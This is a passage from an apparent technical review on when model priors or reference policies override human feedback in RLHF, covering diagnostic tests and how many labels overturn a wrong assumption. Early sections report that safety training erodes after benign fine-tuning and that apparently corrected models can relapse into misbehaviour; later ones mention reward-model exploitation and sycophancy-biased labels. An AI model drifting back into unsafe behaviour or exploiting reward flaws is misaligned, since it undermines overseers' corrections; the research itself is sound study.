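where $p$ is the probability of a good response, $a_i$ is how the model divides that probability among possible next tokens, and $b_j$ is the same for bad responses. If $p$ is high, the first term dominates and pushes behaviour back down. The push is stronger when good behaviour is narrow. A model that always begins a refusal with the same token has a sum of 1, while one that chooses evenly among 100 openings has a sum of 0.01.

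The experiments agree with this. Models that learned safety from a fixed refusal template lost it faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later data was unrelated to safety. Pretraining doesn't appear in the formula, so a model can rebound without a special pull towards its pretrained state.

Such a pull can't easily explain another result from Huang and colleagues. They trained models to be safe, reversed the training until the models' safety scores were close to where they had started, and then trained them to be safe again. Models with more safety training in the first round relearned faster, although all the models had looked equally unsafe before retraining. The first round must have had a lasting effect that the scores didn't measure. Models trained to misbehave showed the same pattern, so a model that seems to have been corrected may start misbehaving again after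 training on very little bad data. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and Huang and colleagues say their experiments are consistent with it but don't directly measure the two terms.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct support for reversion in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen at random or by gradient size, which measures how strongly an example would change the model's weights. Training on examples with large gradients left the models closest to their pretrained versions and furthest from their safety-trained ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the divergence from the pretrained model was 0.14 after training on these examples and 0.18 after training on examples with moderate gradients.

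The mechanism is less certain. Bach and colleagues checked whether large-gradient examples push the weights back along the path from pretraining to the safety-trained model. They found a modest correlation in the final layer (0.18 to 0.41) and none in the middle layers, and call this result preliminary. Many of the large-gradient examples were short-answer tasks, with target answers shorter than the model's usual long replies. Some of the apparent return to pretraining may therefore be a change of format.

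These examples had little or nothing to do with harmful requests, so they gave no evidence about whether the model should refuse such requests. Yet fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 randomly chosen examples raised the share of attacks that succeeded against it from 2.1% to 12.7%. With moderate-gradient examples, the share rose only to 5.8%. Under Bayes' rule, irrelevant data leave a belief unchanged, but fine-tuning changes weights that many behaviours share, so it can erode values unrelated to the new data.

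## Tests that show whether the prior or the feedback decided

Fine-tuning can erode values that the new data don't address, so a change in behaviour after training doesn't prove that human feedback caused it. If behaviour stays the same, the reason may not be that a prior outweighed the feedback. Developers can test for the cause by changing one part of the training setup at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. Statisticians also have checks that don't require retraining.

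### Removing or shuffling the labels

The simplest test is to leave the feedback out and see whether the decision changes. For a Bayesian system, this means computing the decision from the prior alone, and for an assistant, testing the reference policy. If the assistant wrote short answers before anyone voted and still does after users vote for long ones, the votes didn't change the outcome.

Training can change a model even when the labels carry no information, so developers also need a control run with shuffled labels. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) used 251,334 annotations of how people judge actions. Its control run shuffled the labels among actions in the same moral category, so the model got the same amount of training on data that carried very little information.

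*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) weighted responses in training by how much people liked them, then randomly reassigned those weights among responses to the same prompt, ten times in each of four settings. The genuine weights increased the model's preference for well-liked responses more than any of the forty reassignments did. If the weights made no difference, the genuine set would come first out of eleven in all four settings only about once in 14,600 tries, assuming the settings are independent.

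The test can mislead when training on noise improves a model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on maths problems in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. It would be naive to conclude that the feedback supplied only about a quarter of the gain. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and researchers disagree about why Qwen improved. One explanation is that a step in the training algorithm amplified Qwen's existing tendency to reason in code. Another is that Qwen had memorised the benchmark. Given 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8%. A third is that stronger models gain more from random rewards, whatever their family.

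The starting score matters too. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's base models scored much lower on problems in the official chat format. Much of Qwen-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the score it could already get without that format. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same stored responses with the same random rewards and got different outcomes. A shuffled-label result therefore applies only to the model tested.

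Even a perfect match between the real and shuffled runs doesn't prove that the prior overrode the feedback, because labels that carry no information about length would also produce a match. Developers have to check separately that people's choices favoured long answers.

### Changing the prior and keeping the feedback

One test is whether a different reasonable prior would change what the assistant does. Designers who wrote the prior down can check this without rerunning anything, because changing the prior odds changes the posterior odds by the same factor. For example, when four of five users pick the longer answer, the assistant writes short answers if the prior odds for "short" exceed 12.7 to 1 and long answers otherwise. Designers who consider both 5 to 1 and 99 to 1 reasonable should conclude that the prior decided. Publishing the threshold is more useful than comparing two chosen priors,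 because readers can judge for themselves which side of it is reasonable.

When the prior is a pretrained model, developers can swap the base model and keep the same comparisons, as Christian and colleagues did. If two base models lead to the same result, that is only weak evidence that the feedback determined it, because models trained on similar text may share a leaning. If the results differ, the base model affected them, but perhaps only on a question that the feedback left open. The models may also differ in size and ability.

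The test is harder to run on a system that chooses its own questions, because a different prior leads it to ask different ones. To keep the feedback fixed, developers have to replay the stored answers under each prior.

### Reversing the labels

In a label-swap test, developers train one model on the original labels and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped, then compare both with a control. If both models write short answers, the labels didn't determine length. When Bhatia and colleagues ran this test, DPO moved models towards the stance preferred in the labels, but often only partway if SFT had taught a different one. PPO mostly left the models' stances as they were after SFT.

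*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) shows why the control is necessary. It tested whether preference labels could pass on a liking for a particular animal. For lions, a DPO model trained on the original labels beat the control in 96% of comparisons, and one trained on swapped labels beat it in 4%. For pandas, the figures were 44% and 28%. The original labels didn't increase the liking for pandas, since 44% is slightly below an even split and within the margin of error. Without the control, the panda result would look like a weaker version of the lion result.

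Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used a graded version of this test. They took survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and varied the share of training examples with the Democratic answer from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They first used SFT to give eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B different leanings, from fully Republican to 99% Democratic, then trained each copy further on every mixture.

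If the starting point had no influence, each copy would become balanced at a mixture of about 50%. After a second round of SFT, all eleven copies became balanced at mixtures between 40% and 60%. DPO preserved more of the original leaning. A balanced mixture left the copies close to where they had started, and the most extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced. The mixture at which a model becomes balanced therefore measures how strongly its starting point influences the result. The model's exact score at other mixtures is harder to interpret, because training usually exaggerated any imbalance in the examples.

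Some copies didn't become balanced at any mixture when training included GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. Liu and colleagues note that GRPO gives a weaker training signal when most of the samples give the same answer. A model that almost never produces the opposing answer may therefore get almost no chance to learn that this answer would be rewarded.

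A reversal can also fail because training was too short or the learning rate too low. To rule this out, developers can include a preference for something the reference policy neither favors nor avoids, such as a particular greeting, and check that the model learns it. Reversing the labels also reverses the preference for every trait that came with the original choice. If people preferred answers that were both longer and more accurate, the reversed labels reward shorter, less accurate ones.

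### Varying β

In this test, developers keep the reward model fixed and train the assistant with several values of the KL coefficient, β. If the assistant follows the reference policy at the β they actually use but switches to people's choice at a lower β, that is a sign that the prior overrode the feedback. In the earlier example, where the reference policy gave response A 90% of the time and 70% of people preferred B, the switch came at β = 0.39.

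If the assistant doesn't switch at any β, the KL penalty may not be the cause. The reward model may have inherited the leaning, or it may score both responses equally, in which case β has no effect on the ratio of their probabilities. If the assistant does switch, it may be exploiting a flaw in the reward model, since a low β also allows that. Fresh human comparisons of the new responses would show whether it is doing so.

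In DPO, a short run may lead to the wrong conclusion, because lowering β can also shrink the training steps. Developers can avoid relying on the optimiser by generating many responses from the reference policy and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. The weighted share of long answers estimates the share a perfect optimiser would produce at that β. This works only if the reference policy writes long answers often enough for the sample to include them, and it becomes unreliable at a low β, when a few responses carry nearly all the weight.

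### Scoring only the disagreements

Overall accuracy can hide how often the prior overrode the feedback. Suppose the reference policy ranks 55% of pairs the way most people do, and the trained assistant gets 60% right. In every 100 pairs, the assistant may have kept all 55 correct rankings and corrected only 5 of the other 45, or 11%. Developers can measure this by scoring the assistant only on pairs where the reference policy and the human majority disagree. Chen and colleagues split their training pairs in a similar way to show how seldom DPO corrected a ranking.

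This test needs several votes on each pair, because labelling mistakes are more common on pairs where the rater and the reference policy disagree. Suppose the reference policy matches what most people prefer on 80% of pairs, a single rater does so on 75%, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the rater matches what most people prefer only 43% of the time. If developers instead use the majority vote of five such raters, the vote is right in 68% of its disagreements with the policy.

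Even a perfect optimiser would leave some disagreements in place, so a low score doesn't always mean that training failed. Idealised ranking accuracy is meant to allow for this. The reference policy also tends to give long responses low total probabilities, so many disagreements may be pairs in which people preferred the longer response. Classifying the answers that the assistant writes avoids this problem.

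### Checking whether the prior expected the feedback

A prior-data conflict check needs only the prior, the model of how people choose, and the feedback. It is a form of the prior predictive check that statistician George Box introduced in 1980, as *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) explains. The designers calculate how probable each possible result was under the prior, then see whether the actual result was among the improbable ones.

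They also have to choose a summary of the data. Evans and Moshonov argued in 2006 for the smallest summary that still determines the likelihood. According to *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016), this is because any other variation in the data is irrelevant to whether the prior and the likelihood conflict. In the five-vote example, the summary is the number of users who picked the longer answer, and the order of the votes doesn't matter.

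The chance that at least four of five users pick the longer answer is 3.1% under "short" and 52.8% under "long". With prior odds of 99 to 1,

$$P(\text{4 or 5 pick the longer answer}) = 0.99 \times 0.031 + 0.01 \times 0.528 \approx 0.036$$

So the designers' own assumptions gave this result a probability of only about 3.6%, which is a reason to re-examine the prior. An even prior would have given it 28%. The posterior alone doesn't show this mismatch, because it only gives "short" a probability of 89%.

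The warning doesn't mean that the prior is wrong. If 99% of groups really do prefer short answers, about 85% of the groups that trigger this warning prefer them too. Nor does the check show which side won:

- If three of five users pick the longer answer, the assistant still writes short ones, though an even prior would have led to long ones. The check gives 17%, so it misses this override.
- If 70 of 100 users pick the longer answer, the votes overwhelm the prior and the assistant writes long answers. The check gives about 1%, so it warns of a conflict that the feedback has already won.

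A very broad prior easily passes the check for prior-data conflict. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) shows that a uniform prior on proportions can never conflict with the counts, because it makes every possible count equally probable. But *Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014) warns that a diffuse prior can avoid conflict and still bias the analysis.

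The check can detect some structural assumptions. In the earlier example where the designers allowed only a 30% or 45% chance that users pick the longer answer, 35 of 50 votes for longer answers would have had a probability below 1 in 1,000. The check would not detect that the length-only model has no feature for sources, because that model correctly predicts that users pick the longer answer 70% of the time, and the total count doesn't show which answers had sources.

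### Measuring how far the prior moves the posterior

*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) measures the prior's influence more directly. The method raises the prior to a power α slightly above or below 1, which strengthens or weakens it, and measures how far the posterior moves. It then does the same to the likelihood, which is roughly like adding or removing data. The table shows the posterior probability of "short" in the five-vote example.

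| What is scaled | α = 0.8 | α = 1 | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior | 76% | 89% | 96% |
| The votes | 93% | 89% | 80% |

Strengthening the prior raises the probability and strengthening the votes lowers it, so the two conflict. If the posterior responds to the prior but hardly to the votes, the votes are weak relative to the prior. If it responds only to the votes, they dominate.

Power-scaling takes little computation because the designers can reuse samples they have already drawn from the posterior. To scale the prior, they weight each sample by its prior density raised to the power α − 1. Kallioinen and colleagues then measure the distance between the original and reweighted posteriors, and treat a sensitivity of 0.05 or more as a warning. For a standard normal distribution, a sensitivity of 0.05 means that doubling α shifts the mean by about 0.3 standard deviations.

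Kallioinen and colleagues demonstrated the method on a regression that predicts body fat from thirteen measurements, with the same prior on every coefficient. The estimates looked reasonable, but the coefficient for wrist size had a prior sensitivity of 0.12, while no other measurement's exceeded 0.03. Wrist size varies much less than most of the other measurements, so its coefficient has to be larger to have the same effect, and the shared prior was shrinking it. When they scaled the priors to the data, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86. A reward function could have the same problem if the weights for word count and for the share of claims with sources had the same prior.

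Power-scaling has serious limits as a test for overrides. Zero raised to any power is still zero, so it can't reveal a possibility that the designers excluded. It also has no effect on an even prior. In the example with only 30% and 45% allowed, it would find no sensitivity to the prior, even though the assistant confidently reaches the wrong conclusion.

The scaling check can also miss very strong priors. In a simulation where Kallioinen and colleagues steadily increased the conflict between prior and data, the posterior became less sensitive to the data once the prior began to dominate. If the prior odds for "short" were a million to 1, its probability after the four-to-one vote would stay above 99.9% at every α in the table, whether the prior or the votes were scaled. The conflict check would still give about 3%, so both checks are worth running.

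Kallioinen and colleagues caution against adjusting a prior until the sensitivity warnings stop. Such a warning is a good reason to change a default prior that nobody thought about, but designers who chose a prior for good reasons may be right to keep it.

### When no hypothesis explains the person

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) look for missing features by inferring the rationality coefficient κ along with the reward. A hypothesis that explains what the person did gets a high κ. If κ is low for every hypothesis, the person's behaviour looks nearly random under all of them, and something is probably missing. This works only if the overall size of the reward weights is fixed, because doubling the weights and halving κ gives the same predictions.

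In the first experiment, twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot considered three features: efficient movement, height above the table, and distance from a laptop. Bobu and colleagues tried four cases.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | High κ on the correct weights for 10 of 12 people |
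| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low κ under every hypothesis |
| The same, from another starting position | No | Some demonstrations gave a high κ for avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, correct from all twelve |

The third case is a missed warning. From the new position, some routes that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently learned the wrong reason for the route. The fourth is closer to a false alarm. The best path by the robot's measure dropped straight to the table and stayed there, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so their motions looked like noise.

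For physical corrections, the robot compared the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Someone who twists the arm to level a cup may also lower it slightly, but twisting is an inefficient way to lower a cup, so the estimate of κ is low. In a study with another twelve people, κ was significantly higher for corrections to features the robot had.

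Bobu and colleagues then ran a user study, also with twelve participants, comparing a robot that estimated κ with one that assumed a fixed value. When people corrected a feature the robot lacked, estimating κ led to significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the difference was not significant (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated κ, though they rated the two robots about the same on completing the task.

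As κ approaches zero, the likelihood becomes the same for every hypothesis, so the posterior stays equal to the prior. If the robot detects a low κ and discards the correction, which Bobu and colleagues suggest may suit some assistive tasks, its prior overrides the person by design. Their other suggestion, that the robot stop and ask for clarification, avoids this.

The main limit, which they acknowledge, is that a rich hypothesis space may contain a hypothesis that explains the person's choices fairly well, so a missing feature looks like slight noise. A simple space can have the same problem if its features are correlated. With the length-only model, the inferred κ would be 0.85, compared with 2.2 if the model also had a feature for sources. A κ of 0.85 corresponds to people picking the better answer 70% of the time, which is normal for human raters and so would not cause alarm. A low κ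 can also result from a wrong model of how people choose rather than a missing feature, and κ alone can't show which is the cause.

Two 2026 papers that Bobu co-wrote estimate attention to each feature separately. *Robots That Know What to Ask* uses the fact that people who attend to a feature tend to keep it consistent across demonstrations. If distance from a laptop varies widely, the person may not care about it or may have been concentrating on something else. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, so it names the feature and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with twelve people, these extra demonstrations raised a normalised measure of reward by 0.021, while demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018.

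*Asking Smarter Questions* uses the same diagnosis to change the prior. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, starts again with a flat prior on poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. In simulations, this recovered reward 13.0% better than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. But when the diagnosis wrongly marked a well-taught feature as poorly taught, the robot discarded good information and started out worse. Both papers' user studies supplied the correct diagnosis, so they show that targeted questions help people teach, but not how reliably a robot can find gaps in real people's teaching.

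### Finding out who was right

None of these tests shows whether the prior or the human feedback was right; that takes further evidence. An assistant that ignores votes for a wrong medical dose would get the same results as one that ignores votes for useful detail.

Asking users to label the same pairs twice can separate noise from real differences between people. Suppose users pick the longer answer 70% of the time. If every user picks it with a 70% chance each time, they will repeat their earlier choice in only 58% of cases. If 70% of users always want the longer answer and the rest never do, they will repeat it every time. But a consistent preference for long answers may still be wrong, because people can make the same mistake each time.

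Asking raters for their reasons can help with that. If a rater says they picked the long answer because it listed the necessary steps, developers can test this, for instance by showing the rater an equally long answer without the steps. Questions about reasons shouldn't steer people too narrowly, though. In the user study for *Asking Smarter Questions*, one participant who had been told which feature to focus on wasn't sure how much to weigh it against the others.

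Outcomes are the strongest evidence where they exist. Developers can check whether the code ran, whether the dose was correct, or whether the user had to ask again. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, for example, people preferred longer clinical answers, but the results on safety-critical parts of the assessment counted against that preference. Matters of taste, such as how formal an assistant should sound, have no outcome to check apart from what people want, so people's repeated and considered choices are the best evidence.

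## How much feedback overturns a wrong assumption

Developers can replace a prior they know is wrong. If nobody notices the error, only feedback can correct the system. That may take 14 comparisons or a hundred thousand, and some assumptions persist however much feedback the system gets.

### The estimate for two hypotheses

Under Bayes' rule, each comparison adds its log-likelihood ratio to the log-odds. If the prior favours the wrong hypothesis, the number of comparisons that brings the odds back to even is roughly

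$$n \approx \frac{\log(\text{prior odds against the truth})}{\text{expected log-likelihood ratio per comparison}}$$

Suppose the assistant's designers set odds of 99 to 1 in favour of "short", but "long" is true, so users pick the longer answer 70% of the time. Each vote for the longer answer moves the log-odds 0.847 nats towards "long", and each vote against it moves them back by the same amount. The average gain is $(0.7 - 0.3) \times 0.847 = 0.339$ nats per comparison. The log of 99 is 4.6, so reaching even odds takes about 14 comparisons on average. Starting odds of a million to one are about ten thousand times as high, but overturning them takes only about three times as many comparisons, or 41.

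Weak preferences increase the amount of feedback needed to overturn a wrong assumption far more than strong priors do. In each row of this table, the split applies both to the two hypotheses and to users' real choices.

| Split | Evidence per comparison | Comparisons to overturn 99 to 1 | To overturn a million to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.339 nats | 14 | 41 |
| 60/40 | 0.081 | 57 | 170 |
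| 55/45 | 0.020 | 229 | 688 |
| 51/49 | 0.0008 | 5,700 | 17,300 |

If $\delta$ is the margin over an even split (0.05 for 55/45), each comparison provides about $8\delta^2$ nats of evidence when $\delta$ is small. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of comparisons needed to overturn the wrong assumption.

These figures are averages, and even odds mean only that the system favors neither length. After 14 comparisons at 70/30, there is a 58% chance that the assistant has switched to long answers. The designers would need about 36 comparisons to raise that chance to 95%. The system needs about 27 on average to give "long" the same probability it initially gave "short".

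The estimate also assumes that the designers are right about how strong preferences are. If they keep the 70/30 hypotheses but users pick the longer answer only 55% of the time, the system reaches even odds after about 54 comparisons, instead of the 229 it would need with 55/45 hypotheses. It needs fewer because it gives each vote about four times the weight it should, which also makes it overconfident when a run of votes goes the wrong way by chance.

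Checking the odds after every vote takes fewer comparisons than fixing the number of votes in advance. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, among all tests between two such hypotheses with the same error rates, a test that stops when the likelihood ratio crosses a set limit needs the fewest observations on average. With an even prior and 70/30 hypotheses, a system that stops as soon as one side leads by four votes is wrong 3.3% of the time and needs about 9 comparisons on average, while an equally accurate vote of fixed size needs 19.

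Some real preferences are close to 55/45. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two models. Of the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes, six had splits of 60/40 or closer. The median distance from an even split among those six was 7.2 percentage points, which takes about 500 votes to detect reliably. Lee's rule is $2.63/\delta^2$ votes, where $\delta$ is the distance from an even split, for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The table's figures for 99 to 1 are lower, at about $0.57/\delta^2$, because they only bring the odds to even. In a similar dataset on computer code, 41% of comparisons were within 60/40.

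Lee's margins describe whole models, and people may agree even less about individual answers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that in MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, the two experts who judged each item disagreed 50.1% of the time. The scale allowed ties, so in some of these disagreements one expert may have chosen a tie while the other preferred one of the answers.

### A prior that counts as ratings

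A prior over a continuous quantity behaves differently. Suppose users rate how much extra length improves an answer, and each rating is the true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The designers' prior is a Gaussian centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) gives the standard rule that such a prior has the same weight as a number of observations equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Here that is 1/0.04, or 25 ratings.

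The posterior mean is the average of the real ratings and these 25 imaginary ones. If ten real ratings average +1, it is

$$\frac{25 \times (-1) + 10 \times 1}{25 + 10} \approx -0.43$$

The system still assigns more than 99% probability to extra length making answers worse, although the ratings alone indicate the opposite. Making the estimate positive would take more than 25 ratings averaging +1, or more than 125 averaging +0.2.

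The log-odds rule also gives 25 ratings. Under this prior, the log density at +1 is 50 nats lower than at −1, and each rating adds an average of 2 nats in favour of +1, so 25 ratings make the two values equally probable. The difference is this large because a Gaussian has thin tails, so even a modest-looking standard deviation can imply enormous odds. Halving the standard deviation to 0.1 raises the difference to 200 nats and the number of ratings needed to 100. The number needed to overturn a Gaussian prior therefore grows with the inverse square of its standard deviation, whereas the number needed to overturn stated odds grows only with their logarithm. A designer who narrows a Gaussian slightly for convenience may not realise how much more feedback it will take to overturn.

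Votes carry less information than these ratings. If the prior on the reward for extra length is the same and 70% of votes go to the longer answer, the most probable value of that reward becomes positive only after 125 comparisons (at $\kappa = 1$).

The count measures how much information the prior contains. *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* (Jones, Trangucci and Chen, 2020) distinguishes this from the prior's effect on the estimate from the data at hand. This prior is worth 25 ratings whatever users say, but if the ten ratings had averaged −1, it wouldn't have moved the estimate. Counting is also harder when a model has many related quantities. *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) studies networks of correlated variables and shows that a prior's nominal count can differ from its real worth, because the information about each quantity depends on how it is linked to the others. A reward function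 with many features could have the same problem.

### Why real counts are higher

The estimate of 14 includes only comparisons that bear on the assumption. These may be rare, for example if the prior on length is wrong only for questions about medicines, which few users ask. If one comparison in a thousand is relevant, getting 14 relevant ones takes about 14,000 labels. At 55/45, the number rises from 229 to about 229,000. The rarity of relevant comparisons may partly explain why Christian and colleagues estimated that removing the difference between their Llama and Gemma reward models would take roughly 100,000 comparisons.

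Raters can also make the same mistakes as each other. If every pair of votes has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ votes are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and this can never exceed $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.05, it takes 44 votes to match 14 independent ones. At 0.1, an unlimited number of votes is worth only ten. Very small correlations matter when preferences are weak. In Lee's calculations, detecting a 55/45 preference takes 1,051 independent judgments, or 1,174 if the correlation is 0.0001. At 0.001 it becomes impossible.

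Lee found almost no correlation between Chatbot Arena votes on the same prompt and concludes that small margins, rather than correlated votes, explain why some comparisons are hard to settle. But that check can't detect a bias that voters share on every prompt, such as a preference for confident answers. There is some evidence of such biases. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used an automated method to flag suspicious labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, then asked four people to judge the pairs again without seeing the original labels. The paper concludes that labels biased towards length or sycophancy are not uncommon.

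Labels from AI models may be worse in this respect. *JABER* (2026) explains that AI judges tend to make similar errors when they share a model family, training data, prompts or grading criteria, so even a large panel can provide little independent evidence. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also discusses this problem.

When votes are correlated, it should take more of them to overturn the prior. A system that treats them as independent will still change its answer after about 14 votes, so if the votes share an error, it may give up a correct prior too early.

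Features that vary together also raise the number of labels needed, as in the earlier example with a 13-fold penalty. A correlation of $r$ between two features across the compared pairs multiplies that number by about $1/(1-r^2)$, which is 5.3 when $r$ is 0.9. These effects multiply, so overturning a 99-to-1 prior could take more than 70,000 labels if only one in a thousand was relevant to it and $r$ was 0.9.

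Asking annotators to score each feature separately may not solve this. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators struggled to judge particular kinds of error separately from an answer's overall quality. An annotator who thinks an answer is bad may therefore report more errors in it.

### Choosing what to ask

The most efficient way to reduce the number of labels needed is to test the doubtful assumption directly. If the designers suspect that their prior on length is wrong for questions about medicines, they can show people pairs of answers to those questions that differ only in length. This lowers the estimate from 14,000 labels back to 14 and avoids the penalty for correlated features.

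Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a single-author working paper, analyses what it is worth to know where feedback is unreliable. Two possible rewards differ only on a share $\alpha$ of prompts. On those prompts, the labels lean one way or the other by a margin $\delta$, and on all other prompts they are coin flips. If acting on the wrong reward costs $\gamma$, the worst-case expected loss after $n$ prompts is at least

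$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,\exp\!\big(-n\,\alpha \cdot 4\delta\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\delta)\big)$$

Each informative comparison provides $4\delta\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\delta)$ nats of evidence, which is again 0.339 at 70/30. The loss therefore shrinks at a rate that depends on the same quantities as the log-odds estimate, diluted by $\alpha$.

Gaikwad then supposes that the designers have a tool that flags the prompts where the rewards differ. To bring the expected loss down to $\eta$, they need to draw about

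$$\frac{1}{2\alpha\delta^2}\log\frac{\gamma}{\eta}$$

prompts. If one prompt in a thousand matters, preferences are 70/30, and the target is 1% of the possible loss, that is about 58,000 prompts. But people have to label only the flagged ones, about 58. The tool saves labels rather than prompts, which is still a large saving because human judgment is usually the expensive part. If it catches only half of the relevant prompts, the designers have to draw twice as many.

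The bounds hold if labels on the disputed prompts favour opposite answers in the two cases, as the proof assumes, but the paper's wording describes a different set-up. Gaikwad writes that the labels favour the truly better answer in one case and the worse answer in the other. Because the better answer also differs between the cases, the labels would be identical, and no number of them could distinguish the two. The paper describes simulations but reports no results from them, so its contribution is the arithmetic.

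Designers often don't know which assumption to question. Active learning methods choose comparisons automatically, often where the system's estimates are least certain. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels, because the estimate of how much better one answer is than another may be very uncertain even when it is already clear which is better. Their method calculates a confidence interval for each reward difference and selects the pair whose interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero.

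One example has $d$ separate features. People strongly prefer one side on all but the last, where the reward difference is a small number $w$. The standard method needs on the order of $d/w^2$ labels, because it estimates every feature as precisely as the hardest one. Zhao and Jun's method needs on the order of $d + 1/w^2$. With 100 features and $w = 0.1$, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound on the number of labels any strategy needs, based on the KL divergence between the true reward and rewards that would get at least one pair wrong. When preferences are not too extreme, the main term in the number of labels one of their methods needs is within a constant factor of that bound.

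A wrong prior could make this kind of method fail if it were used to compute the confidence intervals. Under the Gaussian prior centred on −1, zero is five standard deviations away, so the system would treat length as settled and never ask about it. Zhao and Jun avoid this by estimating rewards from the labels alone. Designers who want feedback to test their prior should do the same when choosing questions, even if they use the prior for everything else. Like the robots' methods described earlier, Zhao and Jun's method can't look for a missing feature.

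Results from real data are mixed. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), two methods for choosing response pairs consistently produced better reward models and fine-tuned models than earlier methods did. But in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), active selection did far worse than random selection on two simulated control tasks. The paper also suggests that crowd-sourced labels may mix several preferences, which its methods might not capture.

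Lee proves that when every type of prompt is about equally informative, no way of choosing among them helps much. Choosing helps when the evidence is concentrated in a few types, because developers can find those types with a small first round and use the rest of the budget on them. In most of the model comparisons Lee studied, the types were about equally informative. Evidence against a wrong assumption about one subject or feature is more likely to be concentrated in a few types, so targeted questions should help more with correcting a prior than with ranking models.

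### How many labels KL-regularised RLHF needs

Theorists have also worked out how many labels RLHF needs to find a nearly optimal policy, meaning one whose expected reward, minus the KL penalty, is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible value. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, showed that halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the number of labels required, whereas without the penalty it quadruples the number. They also proved that the number must grow with how much more often the optimal policy produces some response than the reference policy does.

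Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, give an explicit number for human comparisons. Their method is to fit a reward to the comparisons, then use it in the formula for the KL-regularised optimum. For rewards between 0 and 1, a sufficient number of labels is

$$\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta + 1}\,\frac{C\log(N/q)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $N$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, $q$ is the allowed probability of failure, and $C$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the reference policy's outputs. With 1,000 reward functions, a 5% chance of failure, a tolerance of 0.01 and perfect coverage ($C = 1$), the formula gives about 120,000 labels at $\beta = 1$ and nearly 80 trillion at $\beta = 0.1$.

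The second figure is useless for planning how much feedback to collect, but it is only an upper bound. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds, with no separate exponential factor, for an easier problem in which the system observes noisy rewards directly instead of comparisons. In that problem, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ under a strong penalty and $1/\sqrt{n}$ under a weak one. The best way to collect data may also depend on the penalty. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) proves better guarantees for sampling from the current policy when the penalty is strong, and for deliberately trying uncertain responses when it is weak.

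None of these results gives the number of labels needed to overturn the reference policy's leaning, because the optimum in these results includes that leaning. In the earlier example, where the reference policy gives response A 90% of the time and 70% of people prefer B, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ still gives A 79% of the time. The untrained reference policy is already within 0.04 of this optimum by the theorists' measure. At a tolerance of 0.05, the developers would therefore need no labels, and the assistant could ignore people's preferences completely. A strong penalty reduces the number of labels needed partly because it limits how much feedback can change the policy.

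Wu and colleagues also show that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the optimum can't raise or lower any response's probability by a factor of more than $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is about 22,000. If a response has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, training can't raise it above about 2%, however many people ask for it.

### When a number of labels is the wrong answer

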